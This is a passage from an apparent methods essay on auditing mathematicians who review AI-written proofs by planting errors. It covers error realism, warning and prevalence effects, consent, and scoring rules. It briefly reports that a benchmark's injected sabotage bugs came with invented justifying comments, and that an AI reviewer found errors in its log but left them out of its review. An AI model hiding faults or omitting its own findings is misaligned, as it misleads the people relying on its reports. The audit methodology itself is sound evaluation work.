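What makes this troubling is how good the imitation was. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic errors at the same step. In more than 95% of cases, at least one matched the natural error exactly. (They report this check only for multiplication, so poorer imitation may explain some of the fall on Sudoku.)

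However, a match somewhere among 10,000 attempts is a weak standard. The program had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact natural error in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5, but in only 30% for Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5 held up better. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor would be wise to match both the kinds of errors that occur and how often each occurs.

These results don't apply directly to mathematicians, whose weaknesses differ from those of the models. The models were looking at errors made by near-copies of themselves, and probably shared the weakness that caused them. An experiment that Wu and colleagues abandoned is of more practical use to an auditor. They asked language models to write realistic errors, and the models often announced the mistake or made one that looked unnatural. Newer models should follow such requests better, but somebody still has to read the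 errors they write.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared errors that a model made on purpose with errors it made by accident. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 either to introduce a bug into existing software or to add a feature, and kept the attempts that broke something. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, which is closer to the pattern in human-written code. The deliberate bugs clustered in a few types, such as one part of a program unexpectedly changing data it shares with other parts. This was partly because the researchers' prompt suggested bugs of that kind.

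Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 55% of the requested bugs and 41% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar difference, but the older GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs. The accidental changes were also far larger, partly because of the size of the new features. They touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the requested bugs. The average in a standard collection of real bugs was only 1.2 files, so an accidental error is not necessarily typical.

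The method is still worth adapting. The auditor could ask a model to shorten a proof or find a new argument for one lemma, rather than to damage the proof, and keep an attempt that fails. The error would then be unintentional and occur where the mathematics was hard for the model, and the correct original would still be available as a control. A strong model may need many attempts before it produces an error.

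### Three tests of realism

Before using a set of planted errors, the auditor can test whether it passes for the real thing.

Blind sorting comes closest to a direct test. The auditor takes 20 planted and 20 natural errors from proofs of similar length in the same field, and gives an expert the page or two around each one. The auditor should mark where the errors are, because the expert's task is to judge whether they look authentic, not to find them. The expert then says which errors they think were planted, and why. People who have read many AI proofs are the best judges, and they should not be reviewers in the main audit.

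Someone guessing at random would get about 20 of the 40 right, and would get 26 or more only about 4% of the time. A score of 26 or more therefore suggests that the expert can tell the planted errors from real ones. A lower score is only mildly reassuring, because an expert who could tell with 60% accuracy would reach 26 only about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for an expert with 70% accuracy. So the test reliably detects clumsy errors but usually misses those that are only slightly artificial.

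The expert's reasons may be more useful than the score, because they tell the auditor what to rewrite. *BuggyMLE* (2026) has bugs injected into machine learning code and rates their realism from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated bugs amount to open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it, while the highest-rated look like subtle, honest mistakes. A similar scale could help an auditor decide which errors to rewrite first. The natural errors need ratings too, because Keramati's students show that real errors don't always get the highest marks.

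**Comparing the types and locations** of planted and natural errors can expose a problem that blind sorting misses. Each planted error might look authentic even though the set as a whole doesn't resemble natural errors, as with the simulated student programs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, annotators record the step number of each error. The auditor can do the same for planted and natural errors, and also note the type of error and whether the step is routine or hard.

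With only 20 planted errors, this comparison reveals little except large differences. Suppose half of the natural errors occur at the hardest step of the proof. Chance could plausibly explain why only 6 of the 20 planted errors occur there, but not why only 2 do. The comparison should also stay within one field where possible. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27% of those in combinatorics, so a collection drawn from all fields would contain many more combinatorial failures.

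**A search for traces of editing** tests whether someone could find the planted error without doing any mathematics. Typical traces are an unusually short paragraph, a definition that the proof never uses, a gap in the equation numbering, or a sentence that sounds human-written in the middle of AI prose. The auditor gives a reader five minutes with each altered proof, and the reader must name the edited page. In a ten-page proof, a guess is right one time in ten. If the reader names the right page in 5 of 20 such proofs, the auditor should suspect traces, because guessing would do that well only about 4% of the time. An AI model can run the same search, and may detect differences in style that people overlook.

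Some traces of editing are hard to remove, but the auditor can keep reviewers from using them to locate the error. Before splitting a host proof into an altered version and a clean control, the auditor rewrites several correct passages by the same method that will later produce the error, so both versions contain signs of editing. The second expert also has to check these harmless changes.

Changes to a single symbol leave the fewest traces in the prose, but they can still look artificial. Mahmud's AI reviewers missed fewer bugs made by a single change than natural ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a swapped operator alters one visible detail, whereas a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

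### Errors that survive the model's own checks

An AI system that checks its work will remove many of its errors before anyone else sees the proof. The errors that remain are harder to find, on average, than those in a first draft.

Suppose a system's drafts contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and its checks catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. The finished proofs will contain 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, so the share of subtle errors rises from a fifth to two thirds. An auditor who planted errors in the same proportions as the drafts would give reviewers a much easier test than the finished proofs do. Systems may also withhold low-confidence answers, which First Proof encouraged in its third batch by introducing negative scores for wrong ones.

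This selection affects the sources of errors differently. The system itself caught the mistakes that are restored from drafts, while referees caught the mistakes in failed proofs after the system missed them. No collection includes the natural errors that nobody has caught, so the auditor can only guess what they look like.

The simplest adjustment is to run each altered proof through the checks that the AI system applies to its own work and set aside any planted error they catch. Unlike a filter based on another model, this is meant to remove only the errors that reviewers would rarely see in that system's finished work.

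The adjustment can go too far, because a model may be better at finding planted errors than at finding its own, as Gemma 3 was in the multiplication test. If a check catches nearly every planted error, the auditor might therefore conclude that the errors are easy when they actually look artificial. The auditor can test for this by running the check on early drafts with known natural errors of similar subtlety. If it catches far fewer of those, the planted errors need rewriting.

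## What reviewers are told and how often errors appear

Reviewers find even realistic planted errors more easily when they know that errors may have been planted. The auditor therefore has to decide how much to tell reviewers and how many of their proofs should contain errors. Either decision can change the detection rate, even with the same reviewers and proofs.

### Four levels of awareness

The auditor's options run from saying nothing to giving almost everything away.

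| What the auditor tells reviewers | What the detection rate measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing. The proof arrives like any other refereeing request. | Ordinary vigilance | The reviewers have not agreed to a test. |
| Some of the proofs they review over the next year may contain planted errors. | Something close to ordinary vigilance | It works only if the reviewers also have plenty of real proofs to check. |
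| This batch contains some altered proofs. | How well they check when they expect errors | It probably flatters their everyday performance. |
| This proof contains one error, and their job is to find it. | The best they can do in the time available | It leaves no room for clean controls. |

Comparing how many errors reviewers find at two levels of warning can be more useful than either figure alone. Suppose reviewers find 40% of planted errors when they know only that the year's proofs may include some, and 80% when the auditor asks them to find the one error in a proof. They are then able to find most of the errors, so a warning or more paid hours might help. If the second figure were 45%, looking harder would help little, and the proofs would need reviewers with more closely matched expertise or a formal check.

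The last option, telling reviewers that the proof contains an error, rules out clean controls because the auditor would have to lie about them. Allowing only one answer per proof can limit guessing without controls, since a ten-page proof may have a hundred steps. But these reviewers know to keep looking until they find something, while an ordinary referee doesn't know whether there is an error to find, so their detection rate is best treated as an upper limit.

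### Closer reading and quicker complaints

A warning can raise the detection rate in two ways. Reviewers may read more closely and redo a calculation they would otherwise have trusted, which psychologists call a gain in sensitivity. Or they may read exactly as before but report more of their doubts, which is called a shift in threshold. A mathematician who finishes reading a long proof often has a list of steps that looked odd, and must decide which are wrong and which are merely unfamiliar. With a lower threshold, the reviewer reports more of these steps, and a few of them may be planted errors.

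Suppose that reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted errors without a warning and 14 with one. Without the warning, they raise false alarms in 2 of 20 clean controls. If that number stays at 2 with the warning, the reviewers have probably read more closely. If it rises to 8, they may just have become more willing to report errors. An auditor without clean controls couldn't distinguish these cases, because the results for the altered proofs are the same in both. The correct passages in an altered proof are a poor substitute for clean controls, because a reviewer may stop reading after finding a fatal error.

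Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, made both changes when they tested whether fake targets would help people find rare real ones. Their viewers, mostly undergraduates, searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a real target. In one condition, Chen and Howe added enough fake targets that 44% of the images contained a real or fake target, and they told the viewers so. In the other, they added no fakes, but two people searched each image.

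In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T. Viewers who knew about the fakes searched images without a target much longer before giving up, 23 seconds against 14, and found more of the real targets. False alarms may have risen too, but less clearly. In the second experiment, the targets were fuzzy, tumor-like blobs that were easy to confuse with the background. Viewers who knew about the fakes did not search empty images any longer. They again seemed to find more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and Chen and Howe concluded that sensitivity had stayed about the same.

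The conditions also differed in how many people looked at each image, so this didn't test awareness alone. The second experiment is still a useful warning for auditors, because research proofs contain many steps that look doubtful but turn out to be fine, which makes them more like the blobs than the letters.

### Why people miss rare targets

Prevalence can have similar effects even when nobody mentions a test. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target in cluttered images, somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

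Part of the reason may have been the speed of the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, misses rose from 10% when half of the images had a target to 31% when only 2% did. With the key, the figures were 4% and 10%, and the difference across prevalence levels was no longer statistically significant. People had often seen the rare target but pressed "absent" out of habit.

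Hasty keypresses don't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Chen and Howe point out that in later experiments with harder searches, people went on missing them even when they could change their answers. An auditor therefore has reason to consider prevalence, even though a mathematician who spends days on a report has plenty of time to correct a hasty slip.

The best evidence about experts comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, gave 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 without fictitious names and dates of birth, then mixed them into the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to a single radiologist. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases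 in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

In their ordinary work the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but in the session they missed 12%. All six readers in the session found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those 7 were visible. False positives rose from 20% to 27%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists may therefore have looked harder and also become more willing to call something suspicious.

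The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made them less motivated, but people may also try harder when they know they are being scored. An auditor can't use this study to separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of knowing it was an experiment. The combined change is still informative because it closely resembles the change from giving reviewers a general warning about the coming year to giving them a batch they know contains altered proofs.

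Some studies of medical images don't find the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors of any kind. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. But Evans and colleagues note that a later analysis of that study's data found signs that prevalence changed the balance between misses and false alarms, which can happen while overall accuracy stays the same.

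### Rare kinds of error

The frequency of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-search game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So even if half of the proofs in an audit contain errors, one kind of error could still seem rare to reviewers.

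Planted errors could also teach reviewers what to look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the displays. They then mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and showed the students where it was. When all the extra targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays but no better at finding Os, and vice versa. In another experiment, which tracked eye movements, people first looked toward shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra displays.

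A mathematician who finds a false citation in each of the first two proofs will probably check the citations in the third very carefully, which may not help if the error there is a wrong constant. The auditor should therefore vary the kinds of error each reviewer receives and randomize the order of the proofs so that no kind always comes first.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the extra displays worked because of the feedback. People who received no feedback still got better at finding the target that appeared in most of the extra displays, which suggests that seeing more targets changed how common they thought targets were. But feedback seemed to help people find the target that appeared less often. An auditor who wants to measure reviewers without training them should hold back all feedback until the last report has been submitted.

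### From seconds to days

Searching an image for a few seconds is a poor model of checking a proof for several days, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over. A searcher makes hundreds of quick decisions about whether a known shape is present, while a mathematician makes a few slow ones about whether a statement is true. No study has measured these effects for research proofs.

Some of the proposed causes seem likely to apply to referees anyway. In a 2026 conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they don't see one. If the last 20 proofs from an AI system were sound, a referee has less reason to redo a long estimate in the next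 one. And when a step looks wrong, it is natural for the referee to conclude that they have misunderstood it.

Boredom is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the attention of 60 people drifted while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Attention surely drifts during a 20-page proof too, but a mathematician can at least notice this and reread the page.

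People who search a thousand images can learn from experience how rare the targets are, but a reviewer with four proofs can't learn the error rate that way. The reviewer's expectations come from what the auditor says and what they already believe about the AI system, so the stated error rate may matter more than the true one.

A realistic prevalence would also take too much reviewing time for most audits. If only 2% of the proofs contained an error, the auditor would need 2,000 reviews to get 40 reviews of altered proofs. At ten hours each, those reviews would take 20,000 hours of expert reading. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their cases to work that the radiologists were doing anyway. An organization that already sends out 500 AI-written proofs a year for review could do the same by adding ten altered proofs, which would raise the prevalence by only about two percentage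 points.

This approach wouldn't work at high prevalence. Evans and colleagues thought that radiologists would have noticed at once that something was unusual if even 10% of cases had been cancer. A mathematician who receives four proofs from a strong AI system and finds fatal errors in two of them may well draw the same conclusion. There is probably little point in hiding an audit from reviewers when a high share of the proofs have been altered.

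### Hidden tests in airports and forensic laboratories

Airports run what may be the largest program of planted test cases. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. The officers know that this happens but not when, like reviewers who know that some proofs over a year may contain planted errors. At many airports, officers who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening.

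The method depends on officers being unable to recognize the fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 such images from their own airport. The officers judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

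The raters knew that every image was artificial, had training in what to look for, and could take their time, so these figures don't show how often officers recognize a fake on duty. When asked first for a general impression, the raters called only 14% of the images artificial. But even 14% would be a problem if officers scored well by spotting bad image editing. The airport's detection rate was 88%, and nobody knows how much of that came from recognizing fakes. In an audit of proofs, reviewers could likewise score well by spotting traces of editing.

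The fakes were more convincing inside bags, where 8% had a flaw or an unrealistic scene, than among loose items in trays, where 65% did. Similarly, an error planted in a dense argument may be harder to recognize as artificial than one that stands alone in a short remark.

Hidden tests can also change the work they measure. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, and officers said it made the job more engaging. Weinberg hoped for this effect when he borrowed the idea from radar operators. It is good for security, but the scores come from officers who know about the tests and may be higher than those of officers who don't.

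Forensic laboratories have more direct evidence on whether people recognize tests. Most of their proficiency tests are open, meaning analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) points out that these tests arrive in different packaging and with different paperwork from real cases, and that analysts may behave differently on them, which may inflate their accuracy. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests that look like ordinary casework.

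The Houston Forensic Science Center took up that recommendation. Its quality division studied how evidence normally arrives in each section, from toxicology to fingerprints, and then submitted made-up cases the same way (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Analysts completed 901 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognized 51 (about 6%) as tests. None of the radiologists in the breast-screening study reported recognizing an inserted case.

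Evidently, staff may rarely recognize test cases that are well made and mixed with a great deal of real work. Both figures could be too low, because staff may have kept suspicions to themselves. The figures also come from places that handle thousands of similar cases, whereas a mathematician unexpectedly asked to check an AI-written proof has more reason to be suspicious. The practical advice still applies, so the request, the file name and the deadline should look the same for altered and clean proofs, and they should match those of real reviews if the organization runs any.

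### Whether to say that an AI wrote the proof

Reviewers also may or may not know who supposedly wrote the proof, and some of Weber's mathematicians said that knowing this would affect how they judged a doubtful step. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested whether a famous name has such an effect.

In their first experiment, 190 research mathematicians rated how persuasive they found three arguments, from 0% to 100%. The arguments were an informal one by Timothy Gowers about the digits of π, a picture that J. E. Littlewood had used to justify a theorem, and a proof by induction from an undergraduate textbook. For each argument, a random half of the mathematicians learned its source.

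Littlewood's name raised the average rating of the picture by 17 percentage points, and Gowers's name raised the rating of the informal argument by about 8 points (an average that includes the students who also took part). Knowing the source made no significant difference for the induction proof, which people found highly persuasive either way. That proof came from a textbook, a less impressive source than Gowers or Littlewood, so a second experiment, with 71 mathematicians, replaced it with a harder proof by George Pólya. His name made no difference either. A third experiment, with 214 mathematicians and clearer instructions, gave much the same results as the first.

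Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that authority matters only when a reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. The formal proofs were short and clear enough to leave little doubt. The researchers predicted, but didn't test, that a famous name could also affect judgments of a formal proof if it was extremely difficult or the reader was short of time. Most referees would read a 20-page AI-written proof under those conditions.

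The study also has limits for an auditor because its formal proofs were established ones, and the mathematicians rated how persuasive they were instead of looking for mistakes. A name could leave the rating of a good proof unchanged and still make readers less likely to notice a false step in a bad one.

Evidence from peer review suggests that company names might also influence reviewers. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer science conference where reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Some mathematicians will give a proof from a leading AI company the benefit of the doubt, and others will look for reasons to reject it.

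The auditor should tell every reviewer that an AI system wrote the proof, but not which system or company. In practice, experts who check AI-written proofs usually know that an AI wrote them. If reviewers weren't told, many would guess from the style, and the result would depend on who had guessed. Telling them that a person wrote the proof would be a lie and would gain little.

The auditor should also leave out any mention of a Lean proof of the host. Reviewers might reasonably skip the details if they knew about it, and mentioning it would be misleading because the Lean proof doesn't cover the altered text. If reviewers ask, the auditor can say that they are withholding information about earlier checks until the end.

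An auditor could measure the effect of the AI label by telling half of the reviewers that an AI wrote the proofs and giving the other half the proofs without naming an author. This avoids lying, but it needs a second set of groups in addition to the groups that test awareness, so it would be better as a separate study.

### Consent, pay and confidentiality

Testing reviewers without their consent is hard to defend, although it would best measure how carefully they normally check proofs. Referees volunteer their time, and a planted error can take up several days of it. Researchers at the University of Minnesota provoked a dispute by sending the Linux kernel's volunteer maintainers deliberately flawed patches without their consent. In April 2021 a senior maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

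General consent in advance avoids most of this problem. The radiologists in the breast-screening study had all agreed in writing to take part before the researchers inserted any cases. An auditor can ask mathematicians to agree to something like this:

> Over the next 12 months, we may send you AI-written proofs into which we have deliberately inserted errors. We will not tell you which proofs these are until the study ends. We will then show you every inserted error and your own results. You may leave at any time, and we will pay you for the work you have done.

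The details after that are mostly about treating reviewers fairly, though several also affect the results.

Reviewers should be paid by the hour, up to a stated limit that is high enough to cover the time they need to finish the proof. Their pay shouldn't depend on how many errors they report, because someone who reads an error-free proof carefully and finds nothing has done the job as well as someone who finds an error. A bonus for each error found would also encourage reviewers to report every doubt, and a flat fee per proof would reward those who skim.

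**Individual scores** should stay confidential. An airport can use its security officers' scores to decide who needs retraining because it employs them and collects many results for each one. An audit of mathematicians may have only two planted errors per reviewer, so a score of zero could easily be bad luck but still embarrass a professor known for careful work. The auditor should store names separately from results and publish only combined figures. Even combined figures can reveal an individual's score. If the audit had only two reviewers in matroid theory, a detection rate for that field would let each work out the other's score.

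Debriefing should happen soon after the last report, and at the same time for everyone. In the breast-screening study, radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final report calling it abnormal. This kept them from following up a patient who didn't exist. In an audit, the same approach would make reviewers who caught an error more suspicious of later proofs and leave the others as they were. At the debriefing, each reviewer should receive the correct proofs, the location of every planted error and the model diagnosis, and be able to dispute the scoring or withdraw their results.

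The one reason to end the secrecy early is that a reviewer might use a false lemma in their own work, since mathematicians read proofs partly to learn from them. The consent form should ask reviewers not to rely on or circulate anything from the proofs before the debriefing. If a reviewer wants to use a result sooner, the auditor should tell them whether it is safe to use and drop their remaining reviews from the main analysis.

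**The auditor should withdraw the altered proofs** when the audit ends. Evans and colleagues blocked official interpretations of their fictitious patients so that no one could mistake a test case for a real one. The auditor needs a similar safeguard, starting with a list of who received which file. After the debriefing, reviewers should delete the altered versions or replace them with copies that have the error marked on every page. None should go to a journal or a public preprint server, where later readers could find them or they could end up in an AI model's training data. Reviewers who use AI tools for checking should choose ones that don't keep the file.

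Aczel and colleagues warn that randomly assigning papers to different kinds of peer review can raise ethical concerns, since authors may depend on the outcome. A dedicated audit largely avoids this because nobody is waiting for a verdict on the host proofs. But altered proofs added to a real reviewing program take expert time from real submissions, so the organization should pay for extra reviewing hours.

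### A recommended design

For a first audit, it is most practical to compare reviewers who know that some proofs may contain errors with reviewers who know that their batch does. Everyone gives the same general consent, and the auditor then randomly assigns them to two groups. Before the first proof, the auditor reminds both groups that the study may include altered proofs. The general group is told nothing more, but the auditor also tells the informed group that its batch comes from a set in which between 30% and 70% of the proofs contain a planted error. Colleagues who are likely to talk to each other should go into the same group.

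The stated range should be true but not too precise. If reviewers knew that exactly two of their four proofs were altered, anyone who found errors in the first two could check the other two less carefully. Varying the number of altered proofs also helps. With 20 reviewers and four proofs each, one reviewer could receive no altered proofs, five could receive one, eight could receive two, five could receive three, and one could receive four. That still makes 40 reviews of altered proofs and 40 of clean ones, but reviewers can't work out how many altered proofs remain in their batch. The auditor should tell the informed group that a batch may contain any number of altered proofs, and keep the mix of batches similar in the two groups.

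With ten reviewers per group, each reviewing two altered proofs, the audit would probably miss an effect of awareness smaller than about 40 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, it would need about 93 reviews of altered proofs per group, or roughly 47 reviewers doing two each, and even this assumes that the reviews are independent. An auditor with only 20 reviewers could still randomize, report the two rates separately, and let later audits add data. If the main aim is a single detection rate, it may be better to put everyone in the informed group and state that the rate is for reviewers who expected errors.

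Every report should also name the step the reviewer trusts least, even if they believe the proof is correct. The idea comes from two experiments that Becker and colleagues describe. People no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones when they had to choose the item in each display that most resembled the target, but they did so again when they also had to say whether the chosen item was the target. In an audit, a reviewer who accepts a proof but names the altered step as the weakest has noticed something and decided not to report it as an error. That review still counts as a miss, but a warning might have turned it into a detection. Asking the same question about a clean control does no harm as long as the auditor doesn't count the answer as a false alarm.

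After the reviewer's last report and before the debriefing, the auditor asks whether the reviewer suspected that any proofs had been altered. The first question should be open, such as whether anything about the proofs seemed unusual. The reviewer then rates how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that somebody altered each proof, and says when they first suspected this. Asking after each proof would give the reviewer the idea.

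A reviewer who has found a planted error will give that proof a high suspicion rating, so those ratings are not very informative. It is more useful to compare the ratings of clean controls with those of altered proofs in which the reviewer missed the error. If the altered proofs get clearly higher ratings, reviewers may be recognizing them by something other than the mathematics, although some may have half-noticed the error. The best reviewers may also be the most suspicious, so reporting the detection rate with and without suspicious reviewers is safer than simply discarding their reviews.

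If money remains, the auditor can return each missed proof to the same reviewer before the debriefing, say that it contains one error, and pay for a few more hours. A reviewer who now finds the error could have found it the first time with more time or a stronger reason to look, while one who still can't find it probably needs a different kind of help. The auditor should count these second readings separately, since the reviewer already knows the proof.

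## Scoring the reports and computing detection rates

The auditor has to decide which reports count as detections. Many are simple to score, because the reviewer either describes the planted error exactly or accepts the proof without objection. Scoring the rest differently can easily change the detection rate by ten percentage points, so the auditor should set the scoring rules before reading any reports.

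### What counts as a detection

A planted error counts as detected if the reviewer's report identifies the faulty step and correctly explains why it fails. The explanation doesn't have to match the model diagnosis.

The altered proof about uniform continuity is a good test of this rule. The auditor defined δ as the infimum of the distances δ(x) and claimed that δ is positive because every δ(x) is, but δ might be 0. The table shows how to score some objections a reviewer might raise.

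| Objection | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| δ could be 0, because infinitely many positive numbers can have infimum 0. | Detection | Right step, correct reason |
| The last line fails because δ could be 0. | Detection | The reviewer objects to a later line but names the cause. |
| The last line doesn't follow. | Ask; otherwise a miss | This is only a consequence of the error. |
| I'm not convinced by the choice of δ. | Ask; otherwise partial | Right step, no reason |
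| The same argument would prove that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the interval without 0. | Ask; otherwise partial | The objection is correct but doesn't say which step fails. |
| The infimum might not exist. | Partial | Right step, wrong reason: positive numbers always have an infimum. |
| Step 1 is wrong because δ(x) depends on x. | Miss and false alarm | Step 1 allows δ(x) to depend on x. |

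"Ask" means asking the reviewer one neutral question: "Which line fails first, and why?" The auditor should ask it after the reviewer's last report but before the debriefing. Everyone who objects without giving a place or a reason should be asked, including reviewers of clean controls. Otherwise, reviewers could infer from the question that their objection pointed to a real error.

A reviewer may also reject the altered proof for another reason without mentioning the planted error. This counts as a miss unless the other reason turns out to be a serious error that was already in the proof before it was altered. In that case, the auditor should set the review aside.

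An error that a reviewer noticed but left out of the report is also a miss. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each. An error counted as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system found 27%. Some of the misses were errors that the system had identified in its working log but left out of the review. An editor would not have learned of them, so the strict rule is right, but the log shows why the system missed them. In an audit, the reviewer's answer about which step they trust least can also show why they missed an error.

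Two separate detection rates are clearer than a single score that gives half a point for a partial detection. With half points, a score of 60% could mean 24 full detections in 40 reviews, or 12 full and 24 partial. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* defines a similar pair of measures. Case sensitivity is the share of cancer cases that a reader calls suspicious, and location sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader also marks in the right place. Near misses can be informative too. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, 12 radiologists clicked where they thought the cancer was, and many of the clicks scored as wrong suggested that the radiologists had some idea of its location.

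Suppose that 40 reviews of altered proofs contain 24 detections, 4 partial detections, 3 rejections for mistaken reasons and 9 acceptances. The detection rate is 60%, or 70% if partial detections count. Reviewers rejected the proof in 31 of the 40 reviews (78%), but that figure overstates detection because those who rejected a proof for a mistaken reason might well have rejected the clean version too.

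Two people should score each report independently, without knowing who wrote it or whether the reviewer had been warned about altered proofs. It also helps to test the scorers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a study of AI code reviewers, found that the original hand scoring had counted six claims in four empty reports. Kwon rebuilt the scoring around an AI model and tested it with 12 true claims about the code and 12 that small changes had made false. The model rejected all 12 false claims and accepted 11 of the true ones. An auditor could test scorers in a similar way by mixing a few invented reports, some right and some subtly wrong, with the real ones.

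### How a benchmark matched reports to known errors

Abouzaid and colleagues published the referee reports on First Proof's second batch, and a team at Stanford University used them to build FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI proof checkers described in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. The team started with all 39 submissions and, on First Proof's advice, dropped those from one system whose proofs each contained many errors. They then kept only the proofs that the referees agreed either needed major revisions or were essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

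Referees often described the same error in different words, so the team gave GPT-5.5 each proof with all its reports and had it list each distinct error once. Each entry included a description, the referees who had raised the error, and an exact quotation of the faulty passage. The team then checked that each quotation appeared in the proof. The final list contained 24 distinct errors.

To score a new report, GPT-5.5 first reduces each known error to its "concrete essence", such as a missing condition or a cited theorem that doesn't exist. An objection matches only if it identifies that same defect, not if it merely expresses suspicion about the right part of the proof. An audit could adopt this rule almost unchanged, and the rule would be easier to apply if reviewers were asked to quote the passage they object to.

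The Stanford team built a second benchmark from 100 papers whose authors had corrected a mistake. In their notes, the authors often specified only which theorem was wrong, so the team needed a cruder scoring rule. Any objection inside the proof of that theorem counts, even if it concerns a different mistake, but an objection to another theorem never counts, even if the original mistake makes that theorem wrong too. An auditor who knows the exact error can be stricter about the reason a reviewer gives and more lenient about the location, as in the table.

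The team checked eight of the matches that GPT-5.5 had accepted when scoring the reports, and agreed with only six. The other two were for submissions 5C, which cites an "almost everywhere" result as if it held everywhere, and 8A, which cites two papers for a fact that neither establishes in general. A report can easily come close to identifying errors like these without stating the actual problem. If a quarter of all accepted matches were wrong, the single-run detection rate of the team's own checker could fall from 66% to about 50%. But eight matches are too few to establish the error rate, and the team didn't report a similar check of the matches that GPT-5.5 rejected.

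They used an AI scorer because scoring by hand doesn't scale. That is a good reason for a benchmark that many systems will run many times, but in an audit with 80 reports, people can score them all.

The benchmark also counts any objection that isn't on its list of errors as a false alarm, which is only right if the list is complete. An auditor who does the same could dismiss a real error that one reviewer found and everyone else missed.

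### Adjudicating unexpected objections

Even a carefully checked host proof may contain a real mistake, though probably a repairable one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, ran their AI checker on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. The checker found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived after corrections. The checker also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

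An expert who neither checked the host nor wrote the planted error should judge each unexpected objection. Nie and colleagues have their checker sort proposed errors into three groups, which also suit an audit:

- **Not real:** the passage is correct, so the objection is a false alarm.
- **Minor:** the reviewer has found a real slip that does not invalidate the proof. It counts as neither a false alarm nor a detection of the planted error, and the host stays in the audit.
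- **Substantial:** the host is unsound. All its reviews, altered and clean, leave the main analysis, though they are now valuable as evidence about a natural error.

When experts disagree about whether a step is a gap or an acceptable omission, the auditor can give the false alarm rate both with and without the disputed objections. Some reviews may be impossible to judge because a page is missing or a symbol didn't print. The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* have a separate flag for such cases, and an audit needs one too.

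Adjudication takes much less work than another full review, because the adjudicator examines only one objection. It is probably also more accurate. When Nie and colleagues had a fairly weak AI model judge specific proposed errors instead of whole proofs, its accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A mathematician told which line to doubt should have a similar advantage. To keep the adjudicator from assuming that every unexpected objection is wrong, the auditor can mix in some correct descriptions of planted errors without saying which they are.

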